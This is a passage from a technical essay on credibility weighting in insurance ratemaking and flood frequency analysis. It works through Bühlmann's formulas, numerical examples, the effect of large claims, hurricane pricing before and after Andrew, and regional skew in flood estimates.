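Setting a = (1 − b)m removes the last term. What remains is the error formula for partial pooling from the first section. Setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives 2bW/n = 2(1 − b)B, and so

b = B/(B + W/n) = n/(n + W/B).

The best linear estimate is thus ZX̄ + (1 − Z)m, with

Z = n/(n + K) and K = W/B.

Z falls as the within-variance grows, because the class's own average may then lie far from its true mean, and rises with the between-variance, because the portfolio average is then a poor guide to any one class. Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, reaches the same formula by treating the two averages as competing estimates of the class's true mean and weighting each by the reciprocal of its variance. The variance is W/n for the class's own average and B for the portfolio's. K is the number of years at which the two variances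 are equal and the class's record gets half the weight.

The derivation uses only means and variances, so it holds for any claim distribution that has both. With the best weight, the expected squared error is (1 − Z)B, which equals Z × W/n. A class with Z = 0.5 therefore has half the expected squared error that either average alone would give.

### Unequal exposures

Bühlmann's first model gives every year the same weight, but a class may insure 50 workers one year and 500 the next. In 1970 Bühlmann and Straub extended it to records of unequal size. Let Y_jt be the cost of claims per unit of exposure for class j in year t, and e_jt the exposure. The variance of Y_jt around the class's true mean is now W/e_jt on average, since a year with twice the exposure averages out twice as much chance variation. If Y_j is the class's exposure-weighted average and e_j its total exposure, the credibility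 factor becomes

Z_j = e_j/(e_j + K).

An actuary also needs values for W and B. In 1967 Bühlmann remarked that nobody had yet tackled the problem of estimating them from data. The estimators now in common use, which Ohlsson (2006), in *Credibility estimators in multiplicative models*, sets out in a more general form, are

W = Σ_j Σ_t e_jt(Y_jt − Y_j)² / Σ_j (T_j − 1)

B = [Σ_j e_j(Y_j − Y)² − (J − 1)W] / (e − Σ_j e_j²/e).

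T_j is the number of years for class j, J is the number of classes, e is the total exposure, and Y is the exposure-weighted average over all classes. The first formula measures how much each class varies from year to year around its own average. The second starts with the scatter of the class averages around the overall average. Even identical classes would show some scatter by chance, (J − 1)W on average, so the formula subtracts that amount and treats the rest as real differences between classes.

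Actuaries usually calculate the portfolio mean m by weighting each class's average by its Z value instead of its exposure. This prevents one huge class from dominating an average that should describe classes in general.

### Three classes worked through

The three classes below are invented, and their costs are in thousands of euros per unit of exposure.

| Class | Exposure in each year | Cost, year 1 | Cost, year 2 | Average |
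|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 1 | 7.20 | 6.00 | 6.60 |
| Printers | 4 | 7.10 | 4.90 | 6.00 |
| Warehouses | 20 | 4.92 | 4.52 | 4.72 |

The yearly costs in the three classes differ from their class averages by 0.6, 1.1 and 0.2. The sum for W is 2 × 0.36 + 8 × 1.21 + 40 × 0.04 = 12. Each class has two years of data, so the divisor is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 and the within-variance is 12 / 3 = 4.

The exposure-weighted average cost across all classes is 5.00. The class averages differ from it by 1.60, 1.00 and −0.28, so the weighted sum of squares is 2 × 2.56 + 8 × 1.00 + 40 × 0.0784 = 16.26. Chance accounts for 2 × 4 = 8 of this, leaving 8.26. Dividing that by 50 − (4 + 64 + 1,600)/50 = 16.64 gives a between-variance of about 0.5, so K = 4/0.5 = 8.

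With total exposures of 2, 8 and 40 units, the three classes have credibility factors of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.83. The portfolio mean, weighted by these factors, is 5.38. The bakeries' premium is therefore 0.20 × 6.60 + 0.80 × 5.38 = 5.63. The last three columns of the next table show the expected squared error of each estimate, assuming the variances and the portfolio mean are known.

| Class | Z | Premium | Error, own average | Error, portfolio mean | Error, credibility |
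|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 0.20 | 5.63 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Printers | 0.50 | 5.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Warehouses | 0.83 | 4.83 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The bakeries had the highest average cost, but the printers pay slightly more because their high average is based on four times as much exposure. Credibility weighting improves the estimate most for the printers, whose own average and the portfolio average are equally good estimates. For the warehouses, including the portfolio average barely improves on their own record.

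Applied to the past two years, these premiums would have raised 250 in total, exactly what the claims cost. The totals match because the portfolio mean is weighted by Z. With the exposure-weighted mean of 5.00, the premiums would have raised only 245. Arthur Bailey, quoted by Longley-Cook, explained that actuaries care about the total because they set many rates at once. They can accept bias in each rate as long as the total is right, and this lets them reduce the error of the individual rates.

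The formula for B can give a negative number, even though B is a variance and cannot be negative. If the three averages had been 5.50, 5.25 and 4.93, with the same variation from year to year, the weighted sum of squares would have been only 1.2. Subtracting 8 and dividing by 16.64 gives −0.41. The usual remedy is to set B to zero, which makes K infinite and every Z zero, so all three classes pay the exposure-weighted average of 5.00. The classes may still differ, but the data show no more variation between them than chance would produce.

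No formula can avoid negative estimates of the between-variance without introducing bias. If the true between-variance is zero, an unbiased estimator must average zero, so if it is ever positive, it must sometimes be negative. *Parameter estimation in credibility theory* reaches a similar conclusion for the general case with several parameters per class. Setting negative values to zero makes the estimate of B slightly too high on average.

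Dean adds that Z is guaranteed to minimise the expected error only when the actuary uses the true variances rather than estimates. An estimate of B from three classes is very rough.

### Car models in Sweden

Ohlsson applied the method to claim frequencies for about 2,500 car models at the Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar, after adjusting for ordinary rating factors such as the driver's age and annual mileage. A value of 1 means a model has as many claims as expected for its drivers.

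| Policy years | Own record | Z | Credibility estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,275 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 803 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.95 |
| 181 | 1.38 | 0.58 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 4.63 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

These factors imply a K of very roughly 130 policy years. The largest record's Z rounds to 1 without any rule about full credibility. At the other extreme, a model with no claims in seven policy years gets a discount of only 4%.

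Ohlsson then added technical features such as weight and engine power to the adjustment, so that the method pulled each model toward the value predicted from its features instead of toward the overall average. The claim-free model's estimate fell from 0.96 to 0.55, almost entirely because of its features. For the model with 181 policy years, Z fell from 0.58 to 0.42, because the features explained part of the variation between models, which reduced the between-variance and raised K. Considerable variation remained, which Ohlsson suggests is because different cars attract different kinds of drivers.

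### When the linear formula is exact

If an actuary knows the distributions of θ and of claims given θ, Bayes' theorem gives the exact expected claims for a class given its record. Bühlmann's formula is the best linear approximation to that answer. According to Mayerson, Arthur Bailey found that the two agree when claims follow a Poisson distribution and the true rates follow a gamma distribution, and when each observation is a yes or no and the true probabilities follow a beta distribution. They also agree when both distributions are normal and the variance within each class is known.

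The Poisson case shows why. Suppose the true rates follow a gamma distribution with mean g/c and variance g/c². After N claims in n years, Bayes' theorem gives an expected rate of

(g + N)/(c + n) = [n/(n + c)] × (N/n) + [c/(n + c)] × (g/c).

This is a credibility formula with K = c. Bühlmann's ratio W/B also equals c, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so W = g/c. In a later paper with the same title, Bühlmann describes Swiss drivers with g = 1 and c = 6.45, which gives an average of 0.155 claims a year. A driver with no claims in four years has an expected rate of 1/10.45 = 0.096, and a driver with one claim in that time has 2/10.45 = 0.191.

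For yes-or-no outcomes, K = [m(1 − m) − B]/B, where m is the average probability and B is the variance of the true probabilities. Mayerson gives an example with an average accident probability of 0.10. If the standard deviation of the true probabilities is 0.005, K is 3,599, so a class needs about 3,600 observations before its own record counts for half of its estimate. If the standard deviation is 0.02, K is 224.

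The approximation can be poor when the true rates fall into distinct groups. Suppose 95% of drivers average 0.1 claims a year, the other 5% average 1.0, and each driver's claims follow a Poisson distribution. Then m = 0.145, B = 0.0385 and K = 3.8.

| Claims in four years | Linear estimate | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

The linear estimate for a claim-free driver is lower than any driver's actual rate. For a driver with four claims, the estimate is far too low, because that driver almost certainly belongs to the dangerous group and a straight line cannot rise steeply enough to reflect that.

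Bühlmann thought a small squared error did not by itself justify using the exact answer, and he added an argument that Paul Thyrion had suggested. Under the exact answer, policyholders with the same claims record together pay their expected cost. The linear formula guarantees this only for the portfolio as a whole. In the example, drivers with one claim pay nearly twice their expected cost, while those with none or four pay too little.

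### Classes nested in groups

Car models belong to brands, and a new Volvo probably resembles other Volvos more than it resembles cars in general. Hierarchical credibility applies the weighting twice. It first estimates each brand by pulling the brand's average toward the portfolio mean, and then estimates each model by pulling the model's average toward the brand:

brand estimate = q × (brand average) + (1 − q) × (portfolio mean)

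model estimate = Z × (model's own average) + (1 − Z) × (brand estimate).

There are now two between-variances, B_model for models within a brand and B_brand for brands. For a model with exposure e,

Z = e/(e + W/B_model).

If S is the sum of Z over the brand's models, then

q = S/(S + B_model/B_brand).

The brand average weights the models by Z. A model's Z cannot exceed 1, however many policy years it has, so using S instead of the brand's total exposure limits what one popular model can contribute. Such a model provides evidence about only one of the brand's models. Suppose W = 4, B_model = 0.5 and B_brand = 0.25, and a brand has 50 units of exposure. If one model supplies them all, S is 0.86 and q is 0.30. If 25 models supply two units each, S is 5 and q is 0.71.

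A model with no data has Z = 0 and takes the brand estimate. Ohlsson found substantial differences among 96 brands, though smaller than those among models, and considered the brand level most useful for models with little or no data. Recent pricing research still builds on this weighting. In *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*, Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025) incorporate a form of it into a neural network, partly to price vehicle models absent from the training data.

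### Modelling differences instead of avoiding them

Bühlmann's aim of doing without homogeneous classes, which he called "purely fictitious" in the later paper, contrasts with the hydrologists' search for homogeneous pools.

The heterogeneity measure H and the estimator of B both compare the observed spread between records with the spread expected from chance. Hydrologists use the result to decide whether to accept the pool, and actuaries use it to set the weights.

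The five invented rivers from the earlier sections passed the homogeneity test as a pool, with H = 0.9, so the index-flood method gives no weight to any river's own L-CV. Credibility weighting gives it some. The chance variance of a sample L-CV was about 0.18²/n for a record of n years, so W = 0.0324. The estimate of B is then 0.00045, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.021 between the true L-CVs, and K is about 72 years. River A, with 20 years of data, would get a Z of 0.22, and river E, with 60 years, would get 0.46. River A's L-CV would fall from 0.31 to 0.26 instead of all the way to the pool's 0.24. Five rivers are too few to estimate B well, but the calculation shows that each river's own record can still be useful when the pool passes the test.

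Credibility relies less on the pool as its members become less alike, whereas the index-flood method relies on the pool completely until someone rejects it. In the three-class example, raising the between-variance from 0.5 to 2 reduces K from 8 to 2 and raises the bakeries' Z from 0.20 to 0.50.

The method also assumes that nothing the actuary knows in advance sets a class apart from the rest of the portfolio, and that each class stays the same over time. If the actuary knows that bakeries are unusually dangerous, their estimate should be pulled toward the mean of a similar group, or toward a value predicted from features like those Ohlsson used for cars, rather than toward the portfolio mean. Bühlmann distinguished differences between risks from changes over time, and his formula allows only for the former. Dean calls stability over time a major assumption that is easily violated in practice,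 since young drivers gain experience, firms improve their safety procedures and traffic gets denser.

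## Where credibility weighting fails

Bühlmann's formula sets its weights from averages and variances, and a single very large claim can distort both. The formula also needs enough classes to estimate the between-class variance, and it assumes that classes are independent and stable over time. Hurricane insurance in the United States before 1992 violated nearly all of these conditions.

### One large claim

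The three invented classes of the previous section had claims of 250,000 euros over two years. The table shows the effect of one more claim of 30,000 euros in the second year, depending on which class has it. Premiums are in thousands of euros per unit of exposure, as before.

| Class with the extra claim | W | B | K | Bakeries' premium | Printers' premium | Warehouses' premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
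| None | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 5.63 | 5.69 | 4.83 |
| Bakeries | 142 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 9.81 | 6.64 | 5.18 |
| Printers | 19.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 6.76 | 9.08 | 4.85 |
| Warehouses | 7.5 | 0 | Infinite | 5.60 | 5.60 | 5.60 |

If the printers have the claim, their average rises from 6.00 to 9.75. The between-variance grows by a larger factor than the within-variance, so K falls and the printers' Z rises from 0.50 to 0.76. The formula therefore puts more weight on the printers' own record just after one claim has distorted it. If the warehouses have the claim, their average moves close to the others, the estimate of B turns negative, and all three classes pay the same premium. K also depends on when the claim occurs, and would have been 24 instead of 2.5 if the printers' claim had come in the first year.

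Longer records reduce these swings only if the variance of the claims is finite, which *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) lists among the model's assumptions. If the chance that a claim exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α), the variance is infinite for any α of 2 or less. (For the GEV, in the hydrologists' sign convention, this happens at a shape of −0.5 or below.) W is then infinite and K has no meaning, but software will still produce a Z without warning, because the variance computed from a finite set of claims is always finite. At α = 1.5, a thousand times as many claims typically give an estimated variance ten times as large. The class's average still approaches its true mean, but at this α halving the typical error takes eight times as many claims instead of the usual four.

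### Capping large claims

The simplest remedy is for the insurer to cap each claim before applying the formula and charge the cost above the cap to the whole portfolio. *Excess Claims and Data Trimming in the Context of Credibility Rating Procedures* (Bühlmann, Gisler and Jewell, 1982) analyses this kind of capping.

Suppose the bakeries have the 30,000-euro claim, and the insurer knows from a longer record that K is 8. Without a cap, their premium is 10.19. If the insurer caps claims at 5,000 euros, and no other claim exceeds the cap, their average falls from 21.60 to 9.10. The remaining 25,000 euros adds 0.50 to the premium for every unit of exposure in the portfolio, and the bakeries pay 6.89.

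Capping claims discards evidence about which classes have large ones. If bakeries burn down more often than warehouses, warehouse owners will keep paying for part of the bakeries' fire losses. A lower cap makes premiums steadier but hides more of this difference. The best cap depends on how much classes differ in their large claims, which is hard to estimate because the data contain few large claims.

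De Vylder's *Optimal Semilinear Credibility* (1976) replaces the cap with a curve. It transforms each observation by a function f and adds up the results to get the premium. For n observations, the best f satisfies

f(x) + (n − 1) E[f(X_2) | X_1 = x] = E[μ(θ) | X_1 = x].

The right-hand side is the expected true mean of a class, given that one of its observations is x. If a huge claim is about equally likely in every class, this expected mean barely rises for large x, so f flattens without anyone choosing a cap. But solving for f requires the joint distribution of two observations from the same class, whereas Bühlmann's formula needs only two variances and a mean.

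Künsch's *Robust Methods for Credibility* (1992) replaces the class's average with a robust estimate, which limits the influence of extreme observations. The cut-off depends on the class's own data, so a class with generally high claims gets a higher cut-off. Gisler and Reinhard's *Robust Credibility* (1993) also applies the weighting to a robust summary of each record. When there are no outliers, robust estimates are usually somewhat less precise than the average. They also tend to fall below the mean when claims are skewed, so the insurer has to add a charge for the part they leave out. With only two or three years of data, there is little basis for calling any one year an outlier.

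### Too few classes

The actuary estimates the between-variance from only one average per class. Suppose its true value equals the chance variance of each class's average, so that the right Z is 0.50 for every class. The table shows how much the estimated Z would vary, assuming that the averages are normally distributed and that the actuary knows the within-variance exactly.

| Number of classes | Chance that the estimated Z is 0 | Middle 80% of estimates |
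|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 0 to 0.78 |
| 10 | 12% | 0 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.34 to 0.60 |

With three classes, the estimate of the between-variance is close to useless. The damage is limited in this example. With the error of the class's own average set to 1, the expected error is 0.50 at the correct weight, 0.66 at Z = 0.78 and 1 at Z = 0. An estimate of zero would do more damage if the true between-variance were larger.

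The shrinkage rule that Efron and Morris applied to baseball averages allows more for this uncertainty. It estimates the weight using J − 3 where the usual estimator for J equally large classes uses J − 1, so with three classes it leaves every estimate unchanged. With four or more, it lowers the total expected error whatever the true means are, if the averages are normal with a known common variance. An actuary with fewer than four classes has to take K from a similar portfolio or from judgement, as Whitney did.

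Even a large number of classes may not be enough if most are small. Van Rijn and colleagues studied deaths among employees insured through their employers, using nine years of data from a large European life insurer, and divided the employers into 84 economic sectors. The median sector had 1.8 expected deaths a year, and a quarter had about 0.6 or fewer. The method weighted the frequency and the cost of claims together, which requires an estimate of how the two vary jointly between sectors. The raw estimate was unusable because it implied a correlation above 1. Van Rijn and colleagues therefore multiplied the estimated covariance by 0.35, a factor chosen to match a pattern in the insurer's disability business. The adjustment was reasonable, but it meant that part of the between-variance came from a different line of insurance.

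### The unusual class

The premium for one class can be badly wrong even when the average error over the portfolio is low. Suppose the bakeries' true cost is 7.50, three standard deviations above the portfolio mean of 5.38. With Z = 0.20, their credibility estimate averages 5.80, which is 23% too low. The estimate's expected squared error is 2.96, compared with 2.00 for the bakeries' own average.

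In general, the class's own average is the better estimate when its true mean lies more than √[B(1 + Z)/Z] from the portfolio mean. At Z = 0.50 this is 1.73 standard deviations, and about 8% of classes would lie farther out if the true means were normally distributed. The records alone don't show exactly which classes these are.

Efron and Morris proposed a compromise, the limited-translation rule, in *Limiting the Risk of Bayes and Empirical Bayes Estimators* (1971–72). The rule uses the credibility estimate unless it differs from the class's own average by more than c standard errors. In that case, it moves that average c standard errors toward the portfolio mean. If the averages are normally distributed, no class can have an expected squared error above 1 + c² times that of its own average. The next table shows how much accuracy this limit gives up when Z is 0.50, again with the error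 of the class's own average set to 1.

| Largest move allowed (standard errors) | Average error over the portfolio | Worst expected error for any class |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0 (own average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A limit of one standard error keeps 94% of the average gain from credibility weighting, and a limit of half a standard error keeps 72%. For the bakeries, whose average of 6.60 has a standard error of 1.41, the stricter limit would raise the estimate from 5.63 to 5.89.

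This rule conflicts with the remedies for large claims. When one claim raises the bakeries' average to 21.60, limited translation with the same standard error would set their premium at 20.89, while the 5,000-euro cap sets it at 6.89. Capping treats an extreme record as mostly bad luck, whereas limited translation allows for the possibility that it reflects a real difference in risk. An actuary can often choose between them by looking at the individual claims, because a high average is much weaker evidence of an unusual class when it comes from one claim than when it comes from fifty.

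### Hurricane rates before Andrew

American insurers dealt with hurricanes by averaging over more years. In 1959 Longley-Cook noted that insurers set windstorm rates from ten years of losses instead of the usual five, because one storm causes thousands of claims and ordinary credibility standards do not apply. He doubted that ten years was enough. Chernick's *Pricing the Hurricane Peril* traces how actuaries repeated this warning for decades while extending the averages to 20 or 30 years.

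The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which develops rating procedures for American insurers, used a form of capping described in *Homeowners Excess Wind Loads* (Bradshaw and Homan, 1992). The actuary calculates the ratio of wind losses to all other losses for each year. A year is "excess" if this ratio is above both 0.25 and 1.5 times the median. The actuary then removes the part above the median and spreads it over the whole history, about 30 years. In Connecticut, only one year out of 29 was excess, with a ratio of 0.47, and the resulting charge was 1.4%.

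In a paper published a few months before Hurricane Andrew, Bradshaw and Homan warned that the previous 30 years in Florida had been unusually quiet. South Carolina had the opposite problem, because the rule treated Hurricane Hugo in 1989 as a 30-year event, although experts thought it was a 100-year event or rarer. Bradshaw and Homan proposed adding one simulated 50-year storm to each state's history, which raised the charge in Connecticut from 1.4% to 3.8%. The simulated loss ranged from about $3 million to $35 million across six storm tracks 20 miles apart, so a single real storm can be a poor guide to the average loss.

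*Homeowners Ratemaking Revisited* (Walters and Morin, 1997) makes the same point with variances. It puts the standard deviation of annual losses at 8% of the mean for ordinary homeowners' claims and, for illustration, 350% for hurricanes. If years are independent, a 20-year average of hurricane losses has a standard error of 78% of the mean. Reducing that to 10% would take 1,225 years of data, whereas a single year of ordinary claims has a standard error of 8%.

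### What the storm showed

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Florida had gone 17 years without a major hurricane landfall, according to AIR Worldwide, a firm that builds catastrophe models. Insurers had based their worst case for the state on Hurricane Hugo, which cost them about $4 billion (PropertyCasualty360, 2012). When AIR sent clients an estimate of $13 billion for Andrew, their reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", a company executive told Business Insurance (2012).

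Hurricane Andrew caused $15.5 billion in insured losses in 1992. The Florida Senate's *Whether Florida's Insurance Laws are Adequate* (2000) counts 10 insolvent insurers, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Catastrophe Risk* (2005) counts 11. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites an industry count of at least 16 failures over 1992 and 1993. Florida's guaranty fund, which pays the claims of failed insurers, spent over $499 million on Andrew, about as much as on all 98 earlier insolvencies combined. State Farm paid $3.6 billion in claims, and its property insurer needed money from its parent company to stay solvent. In June 1993, Allstate asked to drop 300,000 policies, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

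Chernick used an Allstate filing to estimate Hurricane Andrew's effect on rates. Before the storm, the average homeowner's premium in Florida was about $260, of which $4 was for hurricanes. Adding one more year of data to the same calculation raised the premium to $434, including $170 for hurricanes. Andrew did not change the true expected cost of hurricanes. The $4 was almost certainly far too low, but the $170 may have been too high, since a 20-year average assumes a storm like Andrew happens once every 20 years.

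Low rates only partly explain the insolvencies. If the provision was roughly a 20-year average, Andrew cost Allstate about $3,300 per policy (20 times the $166 increase). An insurer that had charged $170 a year for the previous ten years would have collected only about half of that. An insurer needs capital and reinsurance to survive such a storm, and it can't tell how much from a correct average premium. Walters and Morin therefore add a separate margin for risk, which in their example is 131% of expected hurricane losses, compared with 3% for other claims.

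### Simulated storms

After Andrew, insurers increasingly replaced averages of past losses with simulation. In the method that Walters and Morin describe, a computer generates more than 5,000 possible storms, using over 100 years of weather records to set their probabilities. It calculates the wind at each location, the damage to buildings, and the amount that current policies would pay. The expected annual loss in a ZIP code is

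F × Σ (probability of storm × insured value × share of value lost),

where F is the number of hurricanes per year, about 1.3 for the whole country. The insurer's own recent losses get almost no weight, especially if its market share is below 5%.

Walters and Morin call the estimate for a typical coastal ZIP code "fully credible" because more than 1,000 of the simulated storms affect that ZIP code. This number of storms makes the estimate credible only with respect to the randomness in the simulation. Chernick counts five major hurricane landfalls in South Carolina from 1900 to 1996, and a frequency based on five events has a standard error of about 45%, however many storms the computer simulates. A model can reduce this error by using data from nearby coasts, but the estimate then depends on whether those coasts are similar. Walters and Morin acknowledge that the past 100 years may not represent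 the next 100.

In 2004, four hurricanes caused over $20 billion of insured losses in Florida, and only one insurer failed. Computer models may have helped, but the GAO also lists stronger building codes, higher deductibles, new reinsurers and a state catastrophe fund as possible reasons. Models still produce different loss estimates even for the same storm. For a repeat of Andrew on the same track, Insurance Journal reports estimates of about $100 billion from two firms and $70 billion from a third.

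### Losses that strike many classes at once

Capping individual claims would not have solved the hurricane problem, because a storm can produce thousands of claims of ordinary size. A storm also breaks the assumption that classes are independent.

Credibility weighting can give a class's own record too little weight when the same events affect every class. Suppose a portfolio has many equally sized classes with ten years of data each, and the true between-variance B is 0.5. Each class's annual costs have a variance of 4 from causes of its own, and a regional event adds another 4 by changing costs in every class by the same amount. The within-variance is therefore 8. The usual estimator subtracts 8/10 from the variance of the class averages to remove chance differences, but the shared event moves all the averages together, so chance differences contribute only 4/10. The estimate of B then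 averages only 0.1, which gives a Z of about 0.11. The best weight on the difference between a class's average and the portfolio's would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. Correlation between river sites lowers the heterogeneity measure H in the same way.

The portfolio mean is affected too, because all the classes experienced the same events. Its chance variance cannot fall below 4/10 however many classes the insurer adds, so a mean based on 2,000 classes can look very precise and still be wrong for all of them.

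### Classes that change over time

Longer records help with rare losses but bring in older data about a class that may have changed. In Chernick's example, a storm that struck 20 years ago would cause a different loss if it returned today, because more people live near the coast, builders use different materials, and policies have different terms. Florida's population grew by about 72% between 1992 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal. Simulation deals with this part of the problem by applying old weather records to current buildings and policies.

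For ordinary claims, the usual answer is to give recent years more weight. Suppose a class's true mean moves each year by a random step whose variance is 5% of the within-variance. Ignoring the rest of the portfolio, the best estimate of the current mean gives the latest year a weight of 20%, and each earlier year 20% less weight than the year after it. This estimate is never more precise than an average of five years from a stable class, however long the record. But with K = 8 and one unit of exposure a year, Bühlmann's formula would give a 50-year record a Z of 0.86, compared with 0.38 for five years from a stable class.

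Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, says that fast-changing markets and highly volatile claims limit the benefit of additional data. An actuary can estimate the rate of drift from the data, but this adds a third variance to estimate from records that may be too short for the first two.

### Classes are a choice too

Credibility formulas take the classes as given, but classes that suit one kind of loss may be wrong for another. Walters and Morin point out that insurers classify houses partly by how well they resist fire. But a wooden house can withstand a hurricane almost as well as a brick one, while shutters and roof shape matter a good deal. Walters and Morin recommend separate classes and territories for hurricanes.

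Even with a fixed purpose and method, the classes can be unstable. Van Rijn and colleagues sorted their 84 sectors into five risk groups by applying credibility weighting to each sector and then clustering the results with the K-means algorithm. They started with four years of data and repeated the procedure as each new year arrived, up to nine. At each update, 24% to 49% of the sectors in a group moved to another one, depending on the group, even though at least four fifths of the data were unchanged. About 24% of the updates changed a sector's premium factor by 10% or more.

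The grouping was much less stable without the initial credibility weighting. Between 53% and 61% of updates then changed the factor by at least 10%, depending on how the method handled outliers. Sectors without deaths tended to land in the best group simply because they were small, and one death could move such a sector to the worst. Even with credibility weighting, large changes rose from 12% of updates with three groups to 27% with seven.

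These comparisons measure how stable the groupings are, and the study does not test which grouping best predicts later deaths. A single group of all 84 sectors would never change membership, but it would ignore the real differences between them.

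## Partly pooling the shape of the tail

The index-flood method takes a river's tail shape entirely from the pool. Bühlmann's formula gives each class's own record a weight, but it estimates an expected cost, and two classes can have the same expected cost when one has many small claims and the other a few very large ones. An analyst who suspects that tails differ, but has too little data to measure each one, needs to apply the weighting to the tail shape itself.

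### Weighted skew in American flood guidance

American flood guidance already does this. The current version, known as Bulletin 17C, is England, Cohn and colleagues (2018), in *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*. It fits a log-Pearson type III distribution, which describes the logarithms of the annual peaks by their mean, standard deviation and skew. The skew determines how far the upper end of the curve bends, and a short record estimates it badly. The analyst therefore averages the station's own skew with a regional skew, weighting each by the other's mean squared error (MSE):

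weighted skew = (MSE_region × station skew + MSE_station × regional skew) / (MSE_region + MSE_station).

This is a credibility formula with

Z = MSE_region / (MSE_region + MSE_station).

The regional error replaces the between-variance, and the station's error replaces the chance variance of a class's average. Suppose the station skew is 0.6 with an error of 0.20, and the regional skew is 0.1 with an error of 0.10. Then Z is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20) = 0.33, and the weighted skew is 0.33 × 0.6 + 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.27.

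The next table shows the effect on the flood estimates if the base-10 logarithms of the annual peaks have a standard deviation of 0.25. It gives each flood as a multiple of the geometric mean of those peaks.

| Skew | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (station) | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.27 (weighted) | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 (regional) | 4.0 | 6.4 |

The formula gives the most accurate skew if the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated. The errors may be correlated if the regional value was partly based on the station's own record, or if the station flooded in the same storms as its neighbours.

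*Log-Pearson Type 3 Distribution and Its Application in Flood Frequency Analysis. III* (2009) shows that the weights that give the most accurate skew estimate minimise the error of a flood quantile only when the true skew is zero, and derives other weights for the remaining cases. A flood quantile also depends on the mean and standard deviation. Errors in the sample skew are independent of errors in those two when the true skew is zero, but otherwise they are linked, and a weight chosen for the skew alone ignores the link.

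### Where the regional skew comes from

The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates regional skew by fitting a regression to the skews of many stations. The regression uses generalised least squares, as for the index flood of an ungauged river, to separate chance scatter from real differences between rivers. USGS uses a Bayesian version, which also treats the amount of real variation between rivers as uncertain. The error given with the estimate is the expected squared error at a new station, so it includes both the real differences between rivers and the uncertainty of the regional value.

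Catchment features sometimes explain little of the variation in skew. In one USGS study, none of ten features explained more than 1% of it, so the analysts used a constant skew of 0.32, with an error of 0.11. In another USGS study, covering parts of the Great Lakes and Ohio River basins, none of twelve features explained more than 5%, and the analysts again used a constant, 0.086, with an error of 0.13.

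According to the first study, its regional skew is as accurate as a skew estimated from 68 years of record at a single station. A station with 68 years of data would get a weight of one half, so K in the credibility formula is 68 years. If the station's mean squared error is inversely proportional to its record length, a 30-year record gets a weight of 30/(30 + 68) = 0.31 and a 100-year record gets 0.60.

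The station's weight depends heavily on the regional error. The Texas transport department, TxDOT, uses a regional error of 0.123 instead of the 0.302 in the older federal guidance, Bulletin 17B. For a station skew with an error of 0.20, this change lowers the station's weight from 0.60 to 0.38, even though the station's flood record is the same.

### Giving the target site extra weight

In Britain, the Flood Estimation Handbook of 1999 weighted each site's L-moment ratios by its record length and its similarity to the target. Kjeldsen and Jones (2009) proposed new weights that favour the target site and the sites most similar to it, but reported only a small gain in accuracy.

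A credibility calculation suggests why. The standard error of L-skewness is roughly 0.54/√n for a record of n years, three times that of L-CV, so an estimate from a 30-year record has a sampling variance of about 0.0097. Suppose the true L-skewness varies between the rivers of a pool with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the pool's average is accurate. The target river's own record should then get a weight of 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0097) = 0.20. This lowers the typical error in L-skewness from 0.050, using the pool's average alone, to 0.045. The gain would be larger if the rivers truly differed more, but hydrologists try to avoid such pools.

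Asadi and colleagues favour the target site at a different step, when they choose the pool. For a gauged river in the Swiss Rhine basin, they count errors at that river twice in making this choice. They then fit a single tail shape to the river and its pool together, so the shape is still fully pooled within the chosen group. They write that giving the river's errors a larger weight brings more bias and less variance, although one would expect the reverse. To measure uncertainty, they resample whole years, which preserves the dependence between stations, and choose the pool again each time. The intervals for long return periods are narrower than those from single records, mainly because the shape estimate is more stable.

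### Bayesian flood estimates

A Bayesian analysis uses the other rivers to set a prior distribution for the target, then updates it with the target's own floods. How much weight each gets depends on how wide the prior is and how informative the target's record is.

Fill and Stedinger published an empirical Bayes version in 1998, in which the prior is estimated from data. According to Ribatet and colleagues, the prior comes from a regression on catchment features, so a river's estimate moves toward the value expected for similar catchments. They object that the target river's own floods help set the prior and are then counted again in the update. This double counting should matter little when the regression includes many rivers.

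Their own model leaves the target site's data out of the prior. The prior for the target's tail shape is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the shape estimates at the other sites. They estimate the target's index flood by regression on drainage area. They tested the model by cutting 37-year French records into shorter ones and comparing the results with a fit to the full record. The table shows the typical error in the 20-year flood of the Brevenne at Sain Bel, estimated from five years of data. Using only the river's own record gave an error of 39%.

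| Heterogeneity H of the pool | Index flood | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 7.11 | 37% | 18% |
| 1.35 | 28% | 11% |
| 0.17 | 27% | 8% |
| −0.60 | 26% | 25% |

The Bayesian model did much better except in the most uniform pool, which had eight sites instead of fourteen. In that pool, the regression estimated the index flood poorly, and the narrow prior kept the model's estimate close to that value. The benchmark for this 20-year flood, 99 cubic metres per second from the fit to the full record, is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 69 to 200. An error of 8% therefore measures agreement with that fit more than closeness to the truth.

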